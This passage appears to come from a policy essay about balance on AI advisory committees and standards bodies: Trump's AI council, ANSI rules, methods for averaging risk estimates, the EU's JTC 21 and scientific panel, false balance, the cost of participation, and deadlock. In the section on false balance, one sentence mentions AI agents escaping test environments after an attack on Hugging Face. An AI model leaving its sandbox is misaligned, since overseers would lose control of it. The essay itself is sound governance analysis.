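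The Insider's Russian-language article *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг* lists the first thirteen members of the council advising Trump on AI, which is co-chaired by David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Seven came from large technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Three were investors or entrepreneurs, two ran nuclear energy companies, and one, John Martinis, was a physicist. The list did not include Dario Amodei of Anthropic or anyone known mainly for work on biosecurity, consumer protection or testing AI models.

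ANSI's criteria do not apply to the council, but they are a useful measure. Including the co-chairs, technology executives held seven of fifteen seats, or 47 percent, well above the maximum of one third that ANSI suggests for safety standards. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised further appointments. If none of the nine remaining seats went to technology executives, their share would fall to 29 percent. Counting the three technology investors and Sacks in the same category would raise that share to 46 percent. Whoever defines the categories can largely decide whether a committee looks balanced, which is why ANSI forbids organisations to create categories to avoid its requirements.

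The members' opinions on catastrophe are harder to count. One member, the investor Marc Andreessen, argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error", but Sacks later supported a slowdown. So the council does not have a single view, although nobody on the first list was known for arguing that extinction is likely.

The administration that will receive the report has made its views on AI risk fairly clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* names Sacks as an outside participant in the task force that is commissioning his council's report. His dual role is a worse problem for the council's independence than any member's opinion, though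 it is less unusual than it sounds, because presidents generally choose one of their own officials to help lead the council.

A lawsuit over the council's balance would probably fail. The Act's balance requirement applies to committees that a president creates, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the law under which people normally challenge agency decisions does not cover the president himself, so challengers would need to find an agency to sue. The government could then cite *Young* and point to the members' expertise in chips, software and physics. The challengers could answer that accountability is a question of policy and that executives of AI companies are advising on rules for their own industry, much as the police officials in *Barr* advised on policing. That answer is quite strong, but if the challengers won, the most likely remedy would be a notice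 on the report.

Conflict-of-interest law would not necessarily bar the executives from serving, either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Young* that a chemist at a company developing a vaccine may advise the government on rules for trials of such vaccines, because those rules affect a whole class of companies. The same reasoning could let a chip manufacturer's chief executive advise on AI risks in general.

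President Biden's council, by contrast, was made up of technologists and academics, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. Its members included Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They voted unanimously for a report on AI in scientific research after nearly an hour of public discussion. But that vote is weak evidence that academics agree more easily than executives, since few people object to helping scientists use AI.

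The task force has promised to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of officials to lead the force framed model safety as a national security matter, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Consultation may correct some of this, but a group that is only consulted cannot vote against a conclusion, so the council should at least publish the objections it receives and its answers.

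### Averaging two opinions

Even a committee with a perfect mix of opinions still has to reach a conclusion. Consider again the two officials who put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and 0.1 percent. A chair who wanted to treat them equally might take the ordinary average:

(20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = about 10%

She might instead average their odds, using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.001:

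√(0.25 × 0.001) = about 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%

Both methods give each official the same weight, yet one answer is more than six times the other. If the committee had decided to require an expensive safeguard whenever the risk exceeded 5 percent, the choice of average would determine whether the safeguard was required.

A committee's composition also matters. In the table, each member of a twelve-person committee gives one of these two estimates. The median is the middle estimate, or the midpoint of the middle two.

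| Members at 20% | Members at 0.1% | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | about 15% | about 5.9% | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | about 10% | about 1.6% | about 10% |
| 3 | 9 | about 5.1% | about 0.4% | 0.1% |

The ordinary average makes sense if the committee thinks one of the two officials is right and has no idea which. But it barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower. If the sceptic had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the average would still be 10 percent.

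The geometric mean is very sensitive to such differences. If the sceptic's estimate were one in a billion, the mean would fall to less than 0.002 percent. If any member said exactly zero, the mean would be zero regardless of the other estimates, so one stubborn or dishonest person could control the result.

The main advantage of taking the geometric mean of the officials' odds is that the chair gets the same answer whether she combines their views before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both officials see a test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. With the geometric mean, the chair puts the danger at about 14 percent in either order. With the ordinary average of their probabilities, she gets about 36 percent if the officials update first and about 53 percent if she averages first. It seems wrong for the answer to depend on whether the committee met before or after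 the test.

This advantage requires the officials to agree on how strong the evidence is, and people who disagree about AI catastrophe often don't. No neutral formula can combine the views of a balanced committee into a neutral estimate. A committee can often avoid this problem by publishing the range of its members' estimates, with their reasons, instead of a joint number, and then voting on the text of the standard.

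### Who sits on Europe's committees

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, write the AI Act's harmonised standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, published *Bias Baked In*, which found that 55 percent of the 143 committee members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. Far fewer came from civil society groups.

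The count is good evidence that business supplies most of the people, but weaker evidence that business controls the standards. Experts draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on whether to approve it. A company engineer who helps draft a standard may greatly influence its wording but have no say in her country's vote. The 55 percent also combines companies that sell AI with companies that buy it, and their interests can differ. Consultants may have clients of many kinds.

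The figure also doesn't measure beliefs. An engineer at Microsoft might be much more worried about catastrophe than a consumer advocate. Beliefs about extinction probably matter less here, because JTC 21 mostly works on standards for uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring and medical devices.

A 2012 EU regulation requires the standards organisations to encourage small companies, consumers, and environmental and social groups to take part, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. The organisations it funds can comment on drafts, but they do not have votes like those of the national bodies.

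The AI Act's scientific panel relies more on impartial individuals. It advises the AI Office and can formally alert it if a general-purpose model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission chooses the members for their expertise, and in 2025 it invited applications for a panel of 60, with renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests.

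The Act also requires fair representation of men and women and of different countries, but not a range of opinions about risk. A scientist with no ties to a provider could join whether she expected catastrophe or thought the idea absurd, so in principle all 60 members could agree. A panel of that size will probably contain some disagreement by chance, but the Commission would do better to look for it when choosing members, especially as the panel's alerts may lead to action against a particular company.

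### False balance

Balance can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Scientists were much less divided. A committee that gave half its seats to each side would have misrepresented scientific opinion in the same way.

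A scientist alarmed about AI might say that giving sceptics half the seats on a committee is like giving them to people who deny climate change. A sceptic might compare that scientist to someone who predicts the end of the world from a prophecy. But neither can point to anything like the agreement among climate scientists. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, both groups whose judgement deserves weight, disagreed substantially about the risk from AI.

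The objection is much stronger for narrow factual questions. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a committee on agent security would gain nothing from a member who insisted that agents cannot leave a test environment. It might benefit a good deal from a member who thought such escapes would remain easy to contain, because informed people still disagree about that forecast. Organisers should therefore seek a range of views on forecasts and on how much safety is worth, but rely on test results for questions that tests can answer.

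Committees and standards bodies do not need to give every opinion equal representation. Reserving one seat for someone certain that AI will be disastrous and another for someone certain that it will be safe would give seats to the people least likely to learn from the work. A committee needs members who can explain the main opposing arguments well and who would change their minds for reasons they can state.

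### The cost of a seat

A rule that lets everyone take part helps only those who can afford to. Writing a standard may take years of meetings, and most members' employers pay for their time. A large developer can assign an engineer to the work for a day a week, but a charity with five employees might have to cut its services to do the same.

In the United States, ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers" and does not let organisations require membership for a vote. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of taking part keep out small companies, public interest groups or the general public. These rules deal better with fees than with unpaid time, which is often the larger burden.

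Free membership doesn't guarantee influence either, and a long membership list can make a process look balanced when a few members do most of the drafting. According to Oduro, the US institute's consortium had more than 280 member organisations in June 2025, but getting the concerns of academics and civil society into NIST's work was still "an uphill battle". She also noted that the renamed institute was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

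Paying people to participate is the obvious remedy, but whoever pays may choose people who share their views. If one foundation funded every public interest seat on an AI committee, the committee could become more independent of industry but have a narrower range of opinion. ANSI's rules would help outsiders notice this, because they require an organisation to disclose on request who sponsors a member serving as an individual. A public fund controlled by several independent bodies would be better still.

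### Deadlock

People who disagree about catastrophic risk may also be unable to agree on a standard. Under the two-thirds rule, five opponents on the committee of twelve can block a text, whether or not they are right. A company that prefers to have no standard could benefit from prolonging the argument.

JTC 21 is an example of the pressure that delay puts on a committee, though not of a deadlock over catastrophic risk. The Commission originally asked for the committee's standards by April 2025, and the committee missed that date. The work was large and new, so disagreement was only one of several possible causes. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its main round of comment and voting could be published without a further vote. Both measures save time by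 giving other members fewer chances to object.

A committee can limit deadlock without excluding anyone. It can publish the parts on which members agree, such as how to run a test, and leave the pass mark for later. It can also record the minority's reasons and set a date for reviewing the standard. If members still cannot agree on how much risk to accept, a minister or legislature should decide, since further negotiation between experts is unlikely to settle it. The committee can explain to them what each choice would cost and which dangers it would not address.
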